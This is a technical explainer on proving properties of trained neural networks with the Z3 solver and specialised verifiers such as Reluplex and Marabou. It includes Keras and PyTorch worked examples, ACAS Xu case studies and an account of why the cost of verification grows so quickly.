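# Checking TensorFlow and PyTorch models with Z3 and other neural network verifiers

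## What does it mean to prove something about a trained network?

Neural network verification uses automated reasoning to prove that a trained network meets a stated requirement for every input in a given set. If the network doesn't meet the requirement, the same methods can return an input that violates it. Some tools are general-purpose logic solvers, such as Microsoft Research's Z3, and others are verifiers built only for neural networks. Developers build, train and run the networks in libraries called frameworks, chiefly TensorFlow (with its interface Keras) and PyTorch.

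*Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) traces the first attempts at verification to the early 2000s, mostly for avionics. In 2010 Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella, who also co-wrote that survey, translated a network into constraints that a solver could handle. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) considers this the first such translation. Interest grew after 2014, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that tiny changes to an image could change an accurate classifier's answer. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the early work was limited to networks with about 20 hidden neurons, and proves properties of networks with 300.

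"Prove" has a narrower sense for trained networks than for ordinary programs. Alan Turing proved in 1949 that a short routine computes the factorial, which was possible because mathematics already defines the factorial. Nobody has a definition like that for "picture of a cat" to check a network against, which is why people train networks for such jobs. Albarghouthi argues that we can still pick out particular things the network should always or never do and prove those. *Proving that safety-critical neural networks do what they're supposed to* (2017), a blog post from the Intel Labs group that sponsored the Reluplex work, explains that "verified" is shorthand for "verified to have a certain property" and is meaningless unless that property is specified.

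### A trained network is a fixed function

Training chooses a network's weights. After training, the weights are constants, and the network is a function f that turns one list of numbers into another. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The most convenient activation function for verification is the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU is called active when its input is positive and inactive when it is negative.

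A network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output y is small enough to work through by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(x)
h₂ = ReLU(x − 1)
y = h₁ − 2h₂

When x is below 0, both ReLUs are inactive and y is 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first is active, so y = x. Above 1, both are active, so y = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x. The output therefore peaks at 1 when x = 1 and keeps decreasing as x grows.

Larger networks behave the same way in more dimensions. Once we fix which ReLUs are active, every remaining step is multiplication by constants or addition, so the network reduces to one linear formula ("linear" here allows an added constant). That formula applies on a region of inputs defined by linear inequalities. A function with one linear formula for each of a finite number of regions is called piecewise linear. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive ReLUs. In the example,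 only three of the four patterns can occur, because any x greater than 1 is also greater than 0.

### What the solver does

A SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not", and decides whether any assignment of values makes it true. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver does the same for formulas whose basic parts are statements about numbers, bits or other data. For networks, the usual theory is linear real arithmetic, in which these parts are linear equations and inequalities.

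Albarghouthi illustrates the process with the formula x ≥ 10 and (x < 0 or y ≥ 0). At first, the solver treats the three inequalities as true-or-false variables, without considering the arithmetic. Suppose it tries making the first two true. A second component, the theory solver, checks the arithmetic and rejects that choice, because no number is both at least 10 and below 0. The solver records the conflict so that it never tries the combination again, then tries x ≥ 10 with y ≥ 0. These are consistent, so it returns x = 10, y = 0.

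This language can express a ReLU. Either the input is positive and the output equals it, or the input is not positive and the output is zero. One such "or" for each ReLU, plus an equation for each weighted sum, describes the network exactly, and a few lines of Python can pass that description to Z3.

A requirement covers every input, but a solver looks for one solution, so the solver is asked to find an input that violates the requirement. The requirement is true exactly when no such input exists. For the small network from earlier, the requirement might be that y never exceeds 0.9 while x lies between 0 and 2. The solver receives the network's equations, the range for x, and the opposite of the requirement, y > 0.9. It finds x = 1, where y is 1, so the requirement is false.

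If we relax the limit to 1, the solver must find an x for which y > 1. On the rising piece, y equals x, so x would have to exceed 1, but that piece ends at 1. On the falling piece, y equals 2 − x, so x would have to be below 1, but that piece starts at 1. No such x exists, so the limit holds. Here "proof" just means showing that no value of x breaks the limit, which took two short calculations even though there are infinitely many values.

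*Sat* means that the solver found a solution to the negated requirement. That solution is a counterexample, so the property is false. *Unsat* means that no solution exists, so the property holds. A tool may also return *unknown* if its method ends without an answer, or *timeout* if the allotted time runs out first. Neither of these results shows whether the property holds.

The yearly competition for verifiers sets its tasks in these terms. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an unknown or a timeout earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. A tool that guesses would need more than fifteen correct answers for each wrong one to outscore a tool that always answers "unknown".

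### The form of a requirement

Nearly all the properties that verifiers handle share one shape. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write it as

for every x: if P(x), then Q(f(x)).

The precondition P defines a set of inputs, and the postcondition Q defines the outputs allowed for them. A counterexample is an input x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false.

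The most studied instance is local robustness. Take one input x₀ that the network classifies correctly, and a distance δ. The network is locally robust at x₀ if

for every x: if ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ δ, then class(f(x)) = class(f(x₀)).

The symbol ‖·‖∞ stands for the largest change in any single coordinate, so with δ = 0.1 and pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, each pixel may get brighter or darker by up to a tenth, all of them independently. The guarantee covers the neighbourhood of x₀ and nothing else. Another photograph needs another proof. (Some authors, Cordeiro and colleagues among them, use a variant in which the output numbers may move only slightly, whether or not the decision changes.)

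Other requirements come from the job the network does. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed the right advice for a vast number of situations and stored it in a lookup table. Even in reduced form, the table took over 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. As an experiment, researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table in under 3 megabytes. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the angle to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each outputs a score for five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advice with the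 lowest score.

One of the ten requirements that Katz and colleagues checked concerns an intruder straight ahead and approaching. The precondition limits each input to a range: distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, angle within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, relative heading at least 3.10 radians (almost exactly opposite), own speed at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's at least 960. The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which it applied, in just under eight hours in total. At those speeds the aircraft would close the gap in less than a second, so the property covers only a small share of possible encounters, though a wrong output in one of them could be serious.

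A selection of the other results shows every kind of outcome except "unknown":

| Requirement | Networks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | unsat for 41, timeout for 4 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | unsat for 1, sat for 35 |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | unsat for all |
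| Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timeout |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | sat |

The last sat result exposed an input on which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had also hinted at this fault, and the team planned to retrain the network. The other sat result, the 35 failures in the second row, turned out to be acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, and the requirement didn't account for this. A counterexample proves that the network doesn't meet the requirement, but someone who knows aircraft still has to decide which of them is wrong. Albarghouthi is among those who think writing requirements is harder than checking them.

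Each of these proofs covers a single piece of advice at a single moment, so they also don't show that the aircraft stay apart. Katz and colleagues left to later work the question of whether following the advice from second to second avoids a collision. In 2026, 186 of the competition's tasks still used these networks.

### Why testing and attacking are not enough

Unlike a proof, test-set accuracy only estimates how often the network is right on inputs like those in the test set. A network can score very well and still get an input wrong that is almost identical to one it gets right. Adding more tests has limited value. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues consider insufficient to rule out faults in a network whose inputs vary continuously. The problem is worse for images, since a 28 × 28 picture with 256 grey levels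 has more than 10¹¹⁰⁰ variants even if each pixel's brightness changes by at most a tenth.

Adversarial search is a form of testing that actively looks for violations. The standard method, projected gradient descent, uses the network's gradients to move an input step by step towards a wrong answer while keeping it within the permitted distance. It is fast and often succeeds. Any violation it finds disproves the property, and anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input. If the search fails, a violation may still exist where it did not look. For example, testing the small network only at 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2 gives outputs no higher than 0.5 and misses the peak in the middle.

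Running a solver on the results of such a search does not turn them into a proof. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, samples the network, searches for the highest and lowest outputs it can find, and then uses Z3 to compare that range with the requirement. Z3 makes the comparison correctly, but the range comes from inputs that the tool happened to try, so the true range may be wider. In Ladner and colleagues, the developer describes the resulting unsat answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

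A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer. (Katz and colleagues also require a sound verifier's sat answers to be correct.) A tool that computes guaranteed limits for each neuron separately is sound but not complete. In the small network, with x between 0 and 2, h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so y = h₁ − 2h₂ must lie between −2 and 2. This proves that y never exceeds 2. The tool cannot prove that y never exceeds 1, because the calculation doesn't account for h₁ and h₂ rising together, so it has to answer "unknown" even though the property holds.

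Soundness matters more than completeness for safety, because an unsound tool can lead people to approve a dangerous network, while an incomplete one wastes some effort. Completeness is also less useful in practice than in theory, because a complete verifier can still run out of time, as Reluplex did on five of the checks in the table above. The difficulty grows quickly with the number of ReLUs, which is why specialised verifiers exist.

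A developer would want to load the trained network in the same Python session or test suite that holds the model, state the requirement in a line or two, and get back either a proof or a failing input they could run directly through the model. Current practice falls short of this. Cordeiro and colleagues describe training and verification as parallel pipelines with weak links between them, where the property that developers train for can differ from the one a verifier checks, and the verifier reads a translated copy of the network instead of the original. Some tool builders are trying to close this gap. A team at Vanderbilt University entered the 2026 competition with n2v, a Python successor to its MATLAB verifier that works directly with PyTorch, and said it rewrote the tool to make adoption easier.

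## How do you check a Keras model with Z3 in Python?

With the Python package `z3-solver`, a few dozen lines of code are enough to copy a small trained Keras model into Z3, state a requirement and read the answer. This works because a Z3 variable behaves in Python much like a number. After `x = Real("x")`, the expression `2*x + 1` builds a formula in which x is still unknown. The Python array library NumPy can multiply matrices that contain such variables, so the same code that computes a layer's output from numbers also produces the layer's formula from variables.

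### A worked example

Take the network

y = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5)

for x from −1 to 1. Its graph is shaped like a tent: y is 0 up to x = 0, climbs to 0.5 at x = 0.5, and comes back down to 0 at x = 1. So it is true that y is at most 0.6, and false that y is at most 0.4.

Training would normally choose the weights. Setting them by hand gives the same kind of model, with answers we know in advance:

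```python
import numpy as np
from tensorflow import keras

model = keras.Sequential([
    keras.Input(shape=(1,)),
    keras.layers.Dense(2, activation="relu"),
    keras.layers.Dense(1),
])
model.set_weights([
    np.array([[1.0, 1.0]]),     # from x to the two hidden neurons
    np.array([0.0, -0.5]),      # their biases
    np.array([[1.0], [-2.0]]),  # from the hidden neurons to y
    np.array([0.0]),            # bias of y
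])
```

With a real model, `model.fit` would replace the call to `set_weights`. The rest of the procedure stays the same:

```python
from fractions import Fraction
from z3 import Real, RealVal, If, Solver, sat

def exact(a):
    return np.vectorize(lambda v: RealVal(Fraction(float(v))),
                        otypes=[object])(a)

def relu(z):
    return np.array([If(v > 0, v, 0) for v in z], dtype=object)

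W1, b1, W2, b2 = [exact(a) for a in model.get_weights()]
x = np.array([Real("x")])
h = relu(x @ W1 + b1)
y = (h @ W2 + b2)[0]

for limit in (0.6, 0.4):
    s = Solver()
    s.add(x[0] >= -1, x[0] <= 1)  # inputs the requirement covers
    s.add(y > limit)              # the requirement, negated
    answer = s.check()
    print("y <=", limit, answer)
    if answer == sat:
        bad = float(s.model()[x[0]].as_fraction())
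        print(bad, model.predict(np.array([[bad]]), verbose=0))
```

`get_weights` returns the weights and biases in layer order, and `exact` turns each number into a fraction. The next lines are the network's forward pass, run on the variable x. Python's own `if` can't handle a ReLU here, because it needs to know straight away whether the input is positive. Z3's `If` keeps both possibilities in the formula. For the limit 0.6, Z3 therefore receives

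h₁ = If(x > 0, x, 0)
h₂ = If(x − 1/2 > 0, x − 1/2, 0)
y = h₁ − 2h₂
−1 ≤ x ≤ 1
y > 3/5

and answers unsat, so the requirement holds. For 0.4, the last line becomes y > 2/5 and the answer is sat. The script then reads an x from the solution (which Z3 calls a "model", confusingly in this setting) and runs it through Keras. Any x strictly between 0.4 and 0.6 is a valid counterexample. At x = 0.5, for instance, Keras returns 0.5.

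Both answers are easy to confirm by hand, by going through the four patterns of active and inactive ReLUs:

| Active ReLUs | Range of x | y | Where y > 3/5 | Where y > 2/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | −1 to 0 | 0 | nowhere | nowhere |
| first only | 0 to 1/2 | x | nowhere (needs x > 3/5) | 2/5 < x ≤ 1/2 |
| both | 1/2 to 1 | 1 − x | nowhere (needs x < 2/5) | 1/2 < x < 3/5 |
| second only | none | – | nowhere | nowhere |

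As in the earlier network, the second ReLU is active only when the first is. Bounding h₁ and h₂ separately would again show only that y is at most 1, which is too loose.

Each call to `check` settles only a yes-or-no question, but repeated calls can narrow down the maximum. The two results above place the maximum between 0.4 and 0.6. Checking 0.5 returns unsat, which lowers the upper end to 0.5, and each further check at the midpoint halves the remaining interval. Z3 also has a separate class, `Optimize`, that can search for a maximum directly.

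### Mistakes in copying the network

Z3 reasons about whatever formula it receives, so a copying mistake can produce a valid proof about the wrong network.

A likely mistake is to read the weight matrices the wrong way round. Keras stores a layer's weights with one row per input and one column per neuron, so the layer computes `x @ W + b`. Textbooks usually write Wx + b, with one row per neuron, so the Keras matrix has to be transposed before it is used in that formula. If the matrix is the wrong way round, NumPy raises an error unless the layer has the same number of inputs and neurons, in which case the code still runs. *Creating and Checking Deep Neural Networks* (Nguyen, 2021) uses a Keras network whose layers all have two inputs and two neurons. Its code comments wrongly describe each row as the weights of one neuron, although the Z3 formula later on correctly uses the columns.

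The arrays from `get_weights` also don't include the activation functions, so the programmer has to repeat those by hand.

Running a counterexample through Keras exposes many such mistakes, but an unsat answer provides no input to run. A useful test beforehand is therefore to fix the inputs at a few values, use Z3 to compute the outputs and compare them with `model.predict`. Nguyen runs a query of this kind, with inputs 1 and −1, and gets outputs 1 and −1. It also helps to call `check` with only the input bounds and confirm that the answer is sat. If the bounds contradict each other, Z3 will report every requirement as proved, because no input satisfies the bounds.

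Keras normally stores weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers, while Z3's reals are exact. The closest 32-bit number to 0.1 is 13421773/134217728, and `exact` passes that fraction to Z3. Without `exact`, Z3's Python interface reads the digits that Python prints for the number, which can differ very slightly from the stored value. Even with exact weights, Z3 doesn't reproduce the rounding that Keras does as it calculates, so a violation by a tiny margin may disappear when Keras runs the input.

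Z3's exact fractions have to be converted back to Python numbers. *Neural Network Verification for the Masses (of AI graduates)* (Komendantskaya, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) shows how this can fail. The paper's script requests a value from Z3 to ten decimal places and gets the text `0.9500000000?`, which Python can't convert to a number. The question mark means that more digits follow, in this case because Python calculates 9.5 × 0.1 as 0.9500000000000001. Using `as_fraction`, as in the code above, avoids the problem.

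Classifiers usually end with softmax, which turns the raw outputs z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities by replacing each zᵢ with e^zᵢ and dividing by the sum of all of them. Linear arithmetic has no exponentials. Fortunately, a larger zᵢ always gets a larger probability, so the largest output stays the largest, and the Z3 copy can leave softmax out. "The network chooses class c" then means that output c exceeds every other output. Papusha, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Incorrect by Construction*, state the classes of handwritten digits in this way. For a check, the negated requirement is that at least one other output is as large, where `y` is now the whole array of outputs (and `Or` comes from the `z3` package):

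```python
s.add(Or([y[j] >= y[c] for j in range(len(y)) if j != c]))
```

This shortcut only works for requirements about which class scores highest, not for ones like "the network is at least 90% confident", which depend on the probabilities themselves.

### What people have checked this way

Nguyen's network has two inputs, i₀ and i₁, two hidden layers and two outputs, o₀ and o₁. It has no biases, and each neuron has its own name in the formula. The first hidden layer computes ReLU(i₀ − i₁) and ReLU(i₀ + i₁). Z3 proves that if i₀ − i₁ is positive and i₀ + i₁ is not, then o₀ is greater than o₁. These conditions don't limit the size of the inputs, so the proof covers an unbounded region. Without the condition on i₀ + i₁, the claim fails, and Z3 returns the counterexample i₀ = 4 and i₁ = 7/2, where o₀ is −1/2 and o₁ is 1/2.

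In an example closer to real use, the programmer Philip Zucker trained a Keras network to imitate the Chebyshev polynomial 8x⁴ − 8x² + 1 for x between −1 and 1 (*Verifying a neural network with z3*, philzook58, 2019). The network has hidden layers of 20 and 25 ReLUs. A polynomial has an exact definition, unlike "picture of a cat", so Z3 can compare the network with it directly. Zucker asks Z3 for an x in that range where the two differ by 0.5 or more. If Z3 finds one, the script runs it through Keras and prints the error. Zucker's graphs had already suggested an error of around 0.5 at the two ends of the range.

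The layers in this network have different sizes, which is how Zucker discovered that Keras's matrices needed transposing. The script also shows how easy it is to state a requirement backwards. Z3's `prove` function takes the requirement itself and negates it internally. A commented-out line in the script gives `prove` the claim that the error is at least 0.2 everywhere, when the requirement should be that the error is below 0.2 everywhere, so a good fit would count as a counterexample.

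Zucker found that Z3 coped easily with this network, but highly doubted that the method would scale to realistic ones. The experiment can't settle that, because having just one input makes the problem unusually easy. In principle, 45 ReLUs have 2⁴⁵ patterns, about 35 trillion. But as x moves along a line, the first layer can change its pattern at most 20 times, which leaves 21 stretches. Within each stretch, each of the 25 neurons in the next layer can switch at most once. That makes at most 21 × 26 = 546 pieces. Networks with hundreds of inputs have no such limit. (In one respect, Zucker's query is harder than most, since x⁴ is not linear. Z3 has a separate method for polynomials, and its solutions can be irrational, in which case the script would need an approximation instead of a fraction.)

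In a 2019 paper, Komendantskaya and colleagues, who were introducing artificial intelligence students at Heriot-Watt University to verification, described a different way to combine the two tools. Z3 generates points on a grid, and Python runs the network on each of them. Their example is a single neuron trained to compute "and", which should output 1 whenever both inputs lie between 0.7 and 1.5. This is testing, and it becomes a proof only if someone shows separately, on paper, that the grid is fine enough to cover the region. The grid in their code has 36 points and stops at 0.95, so the rest of the region is untested. The requirement still holds, because both weights are positive. The weighted sum is therefore lowest when both inputs are 0.7, where it is about 0.09 above the threshold.

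They were too pessimistic in concluding that using Z3 from Python would always mean generating points and then testing them. They reasoned that Z3 has no access to Python's objects. It indeed can't look inside a Keras model, but it can reason about a copy of the weights, as it did in Zucker's script later that year.

### Sapphire, StarChild and Lazuli

Writing the copy by hand for each model is tedious and risky, so several people tried to automate it. Wen Kokke, a colleague of Komendantskaya's at Heriot-Watt, began Sapphire in February 2020. Ecosyste.ms' *sapphire*, an entry in an index of open-source software, lists it as "A library for translating TensorFlow models to z3." Sapphire automates the steps in the worked example.

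Kokke also worked on a more ambitious approach. Kokke, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2020), in *Neural networks, secure by construction*, present two libraries, StarChild and Lazuli, in which the requirement becomes part of the network's type. Most programming languages have types such as "integer". A refinement type adds a condition, as in "integers greater than five", and an SMT solver checks that the program respects it. StarChild uses F*, a language from Microsoft, and Lazuli uses Liquid Haskell, an extension of Haskell. In mathematical notation, the type of the tent-shaped network would be

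f : (x : ℝ {−1 ≤ x ≤ 1}) → (y : ℝ {y ≤ 0.6})

The condition on x is the precondition, and the condition on y is the postcondition. The type checker sends the query to Z3, so the user doesn't have to interact with the solver. If 0.6 were replaced with 0.4, the program would fail the type check, much as it would if it passed text to a function that expects a number.

The slides for the talk *Continuous Verification of Machine Learning* (Komendantskaya, Kienitz and Kokke, 2020) set out the steps for F*. The developer trains the network in Keras, exports it automatically to F*, writes the requirement as a type and runs the type checker. For the export, a Python script in the repository of the *StarChild* library (Kokke, Komendantskaya and Kienitz, 2020) reads a saved Keras model and writes an F* file. The script handles only some kinds of model. StarChild itself supports ordinary feedforward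 networks with ReLU, sigmoid and softmax.

Another advantage of StarChild's types is that they include the size of each layer, so F* rejects layers that don't fit together before any proof begins. This check wouldn't catch a transposed square matrix, since its size is still right. *CheckINN* (Desmartin, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar library for the theorem prover Imandra, which has no refinement types, so the library has to check sizes while the program runs. *CheckINN* also notes that the F* work proves only robustness.

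Even with types, you are still verifying a copy of the Keras model, and the conversion can make that copy differ from the original. In the 2019 teaching paper, for example, Komendantskaya and colleagues prove in F* that their "and" neuron is robust, but they first round its weights to three decimal places, so the proof is about a slightly different neuron.

StarChild's "and" example has a larger gap. It uses a sigmoid, a curve that approaches 0 and 1 but never reaches them. The F* code asserts that the output is exactly 0 when one input is within 0.24 of 0 and the other is within 0.24 of 1. But for inputs of 0.24 and 1.24, the neuron's weighted sum is exactly −2, and the sigmoid of −2 is about 0.12. The assertion can hold only if straight lines replace the curve, and the talk recommends making activation functions linear in this way. The gate still works, because an output of 0.12 counts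 as "false", but the proof applies to the simplified neuron. The slides say that their methods "can verify a different object".

The larger experiments used Fashion MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. StarChild comes with two networks trained on it. The one in the converter's example takes 100 numbers as input, and its file name indicates that the training script compressed each picture to produce them. The network has 64 ReLUs and 10 outputs, with 7,114 weights and biases in all. According to the repository, F* "chokes up" on type checking the larger of the two networks. Kokke and colleagues conclude that their approach could make verification much less work for users, but that SMT solvers don't scale to the sizes required.

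The paper that accompanies the talk (Komendantskaya, Kokke and Kienitz, 2020) gives the example of a modest network for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. It has 784 inputs, 128 ReLUs and 10 outputs, with 101,770 weights and biases in total. Each input feeds all 128 ReLUs, and each ReLU feeds all 10 outputs, so each input appears at least 1,280 times in the query. Giving each neuron a name, as Nguyen does, would reduce this to 128, but the query would still contain all the ReLUs. Komendantskaya, Kokke and Kienitz expect a query like this to overwhelm any SMT solver.

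### From PyTorch to Z3

Papusha and colleagues built the equivalent for PyTorch at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Their package, Lantern, accepts a network in PyTorch's `Sequential` container, which runs its layers one after another. The layers can be `Linear`, `ReLU` or `Hardtanh`, which limits values to between −1 and 1. For each layer, Lantern creates Z3 variables for the inputs and outputs and adds the formulas that connect them. It then sets each layer's outputs equal to the next layer's inputs. Lantern returns all the formulas and the variables for the network's inputs and outputs, and the user adds a requirement.

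Lantern can convert PyTorch's 32-bit numbers to real numbers without loss, but the team found that the exact arithmetic often took up most of the running time. Even moderately sized networks ran faster with Z3's floating-point arithmetic. Lantern can also round the weights to a chosen number of bits. The result is still a working PyTorch model, so a developer can deploy the same rounded network that Z3 analysed, though the rounding makes it somewhat less accurate.

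The first test used a tiny digit classifier with two layers of ten neurons. Each image was compressed to 30 numbers, and the classifier was right 72% of the time. Z3 found that changing each of the 30 numbers by at most 0.4 could make the classifier read a particular "1" as a "7".

In the main experiment, the team used Z3 to look for changes to the network instead of the input. They kept the weights of a somewhat larger classifier fixed and let Z3 adjust each bias by up to 0.25. Biases are only added, so the formulas stay linear, whereas unknown weights would be multiplied by unknown neuron values. The new biases had to keep ten chosen images correctly classified and make the network classify one particular "1" as a "7". Z3 found biases that did this, and overall accuracy fell from 93.0% to 87.4%. The team points out that someone could use the same method to plant errors in a model that others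 download.

With exact arithmetic, the search took four hours. After the team rounded the network to 10 bits and switched to floating-point arithmetic, each query took 30 minutes. These times don't show how long a robustness check would take, because the query contained eleven copies of the network, one for each image, and the unknowns were the biases. It's also unclear how much of the speedup came from rounding and how much from switching to floating-point arithmetic.

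*NeuralVerifier* takes the same approach in the Julia programming language. It provides Z3 versions of common layers, including convolution and pooling, but according to its documentation, checks on very large networks will probably "take a while".

### Which projects are still maintained

Z3 is in active development. Its package page, *an efficient SMT solver library* (The Z3 Theorem Prover Project, 2026), lists six releases between 14 October and 11 November 2026, the latest of which is version 5.4.1.0.

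The packages built on top of it have been less well maintained. Sapphire's last recorded change was in December 2020, and Ecosyste.ms' *Lazuli* entry dates that package's last change to November 2022. The owner of *StarChild* made its repository read-only in September 2023.

Lantern has never had a formal release. Its repository, JHUAPL's *Lantern*, specifies PyTorch 1.5.0 and Z3 package 4.8.7.0, both from around 2020. The developers found Z3's linear real arithmetic stable from version to version but noticed changes in its floating-point solvers, and Lantern's speedup came from those solvers. For a small Keras or PyTorch network today, a short script that calls the current version of Z3 directly is a safer choice than any of these packages.

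## Why does plain Z3 stop scaling, and what do specialised verifiers do instead?

Z3 easily handled Zucker's polynomial network, which had 45 ReLUs and one input. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs. In 2017, Katz and colleagues gave Z3 four hours for each of eight queries about such networks, and it solved none. General-purpose solvers struggle at this size mainly because of how they treat ReLUs, and the first specialised verifiers were attempts to treat them differently.

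### Why the cost grows so fast

Each ReLU is an "or" in Z3's formula, so the SAT part of the solver has to choose one case for each ReLU before the theory solver can check the arithmetic. A single check is fast, but if n ReLUs could be either active or inactive over the permitted inputs, Z3 may have to check up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for n = 300.

A clever search can skip most of these combinations, but probably no method can do so every time. Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. You can check a proposed input quickly by running the network. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions are quick to check, and nobody has found an algorithm that solves any of them quickly in every case.

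To show that the problem is hard, they translated a standard NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them at once. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU is enough to compute this clause:

1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + (1 − r)))

The result is 0 if all three parts are false, and 1 otherwise. A network that adds up the results for m clauses can output m exactly when the formula has a solution. (The proof also has to exclude inputs such as 0.5. The paper's expression for this, max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), doesn't exclude them, since it is 0 at x = 0.5. But the gap is easy to fill: for x between 0 and 1, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 only when x is 0 or 1.)

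NP-completeness describes the worst case, and real networks are often much easier to verify, but general solvers still do badly on them. Katz and colleagues attribute this to the solvers' lack of direct support for ReLUs and their use of exact arithmetic. The numerators and denominators of exact fractions can become very long, and a query about a large network can require millions of steps that multiply and divide these fractions. They estimate that this makes exact arithmetic at least ten times slower than floating point.

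Z3 also receives the network as a flat list of formulas that doesn't mark the layers. A tool that has the layers can compute the range of values at each one and find the ReLUs that stay active or stay inactive for every allowed input. For example, if x lies between −1 and 0 in the tent-shaped network y = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5), both ReLUs are inactive, so neither needs a case split. General solvers can derive such bounds from individual equations, but they often do so sparingly because it takes time.

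### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Reluplex builds on simplex, a standard algorithm for problems that consist only of linear equations and limits on the variables. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable and ensures that the equations always hold. If a variable is outside its limits, simplex moves it back inside and adjusts other variables to match. This may push another variable out of its limits, which simplex then fixes. Once every variable is within its limits, the trial values are a solution. If a variable is outside its limits and none of the variables it depends on has room to move in the right direction, there is no solution.

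Katz and colleagues extended this to ReLUs by giving each one two variables, b for the value before the ReLU and f for the value after it. Linear equations connect b to the previous layer and f to the next. The condition f = max(0, b) may be false for a while, just as a variable may be outside its limits for a while. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Use simplex to bring all variables within their limits. If this is impossible, the answer is unsat.
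2. If every ReLU now satisfies f = max(0, b), the answer is sat.
3. Otherwise, choose a ReLU that doesn't, and repair it by changing f to match b or b to match f. Then go back to step 1.
4. If the same ReLU keeps breaking, split the problem into one case where it is active and one where it is inactive. In the experiments, this happened after five repairs.

For the tent-shaped network, the equations are b₁ = x, b₂ = x − 0.5 and y = f₁ − 2f₂, with x from −1 to 1. Suppose we ask whether y can reach 0.45. At x = 0, f₁, f₂ and y are all 0, so the solver raises y to 0.45 by raising f₁ to 0.45. This violates the first ReLU, because b₁ is still 0. The solver repairs it by setting b₁ to 0.45, which moves x to 0.45 and b₂ to −0.05. The second ReLU still holds, because b₂ is negative and f₂ is 0, so the solver returns sat without any split.

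If we ask whether y can reach 0.6, the same steps lead to x = 0.6. But b₂ is then 0.1, so f₂ has to rise to 0.1, and y drops to 0.4. To bring y back to 0.6, f₁ and x have to rise to 0.8, which raises b₂ to 0.3, and so on until x would have to exceed 1. Repairs alone don't settle the question, so the algorithm splits the ReLUs into active and inactive cases. If the first ReLU is inactive, y can't be positive. If it is active, splitting the second ReLU leaves two linear problems. One requires x ≥ 0.6 and x ≤ 0.5, and the other requires 1 − x ≥ 0.6 and x ≥ 0.5. Neither has a solution, so the answer is unsat.

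The eight queries that Z3 could not solve were part of a comparison on two ACAS Xu networks, which included Reluplex, four SMT solvers and Gurobi. Gurobi is a commercial solver for linear programs, which are problems of maximising or minimising a linear expression under linear constraints.

| Solver | Queries solved, out of 8 | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 0 | – |
| CVC4 | 0 | – |
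| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSAT | 2 | 34 minutes and 2 hours 43 minutes |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 second each |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

Gurobi was quick when it could avoid splitting and otherwise timed out. All eight queries checked whether one output could reach a certain value, and it always could, so the comparison doesn't cover unsat queries, where a solver has to rule out every case. The solver versions are also nearly ten years old, so the times are weak evidence of how Z3 would perform today, although the worst-case growth hasn't changed.

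Reluplex was fast partly because of these repairs, but it also tightened the limits on variables as it went. After it had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the tighter limits often fixed the state of all the others. For the requirement about an intruder ahead and approaching, it needed an average of 1,240 splits per network, compared with up to 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations. Using floating-point arithmetic also made it faster. The team monitored the rounding error and reset the equations when it grew too large, but acknowledged that this doesn't guarantee soundness.

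### From Reluplex to Marabou

Many of the same researchers went on to build Marabou, which started as a complete rewrite of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) explains that the current version uses a new procedure, DeepSoI, by default instead of repairing ReLUs one by one. DeepSoI adds up how far all the ReLUs are from being correct and tries to reduce the total. If the total reaches zero, the trial values describe a real counterexample. Otherwise, Marabou splits on the ReLU with the greatest estimated effect on the total. The team found that DeepSoI consistently outperformed the old procedure.

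Splitting also takes less computation in Marabou 2.0, which rewrites each ReLU in advance so that choosing a side only changes the limits on a variable and never adds an equation. Wu and colleagues report that this more than halved the running time of the simplex component.

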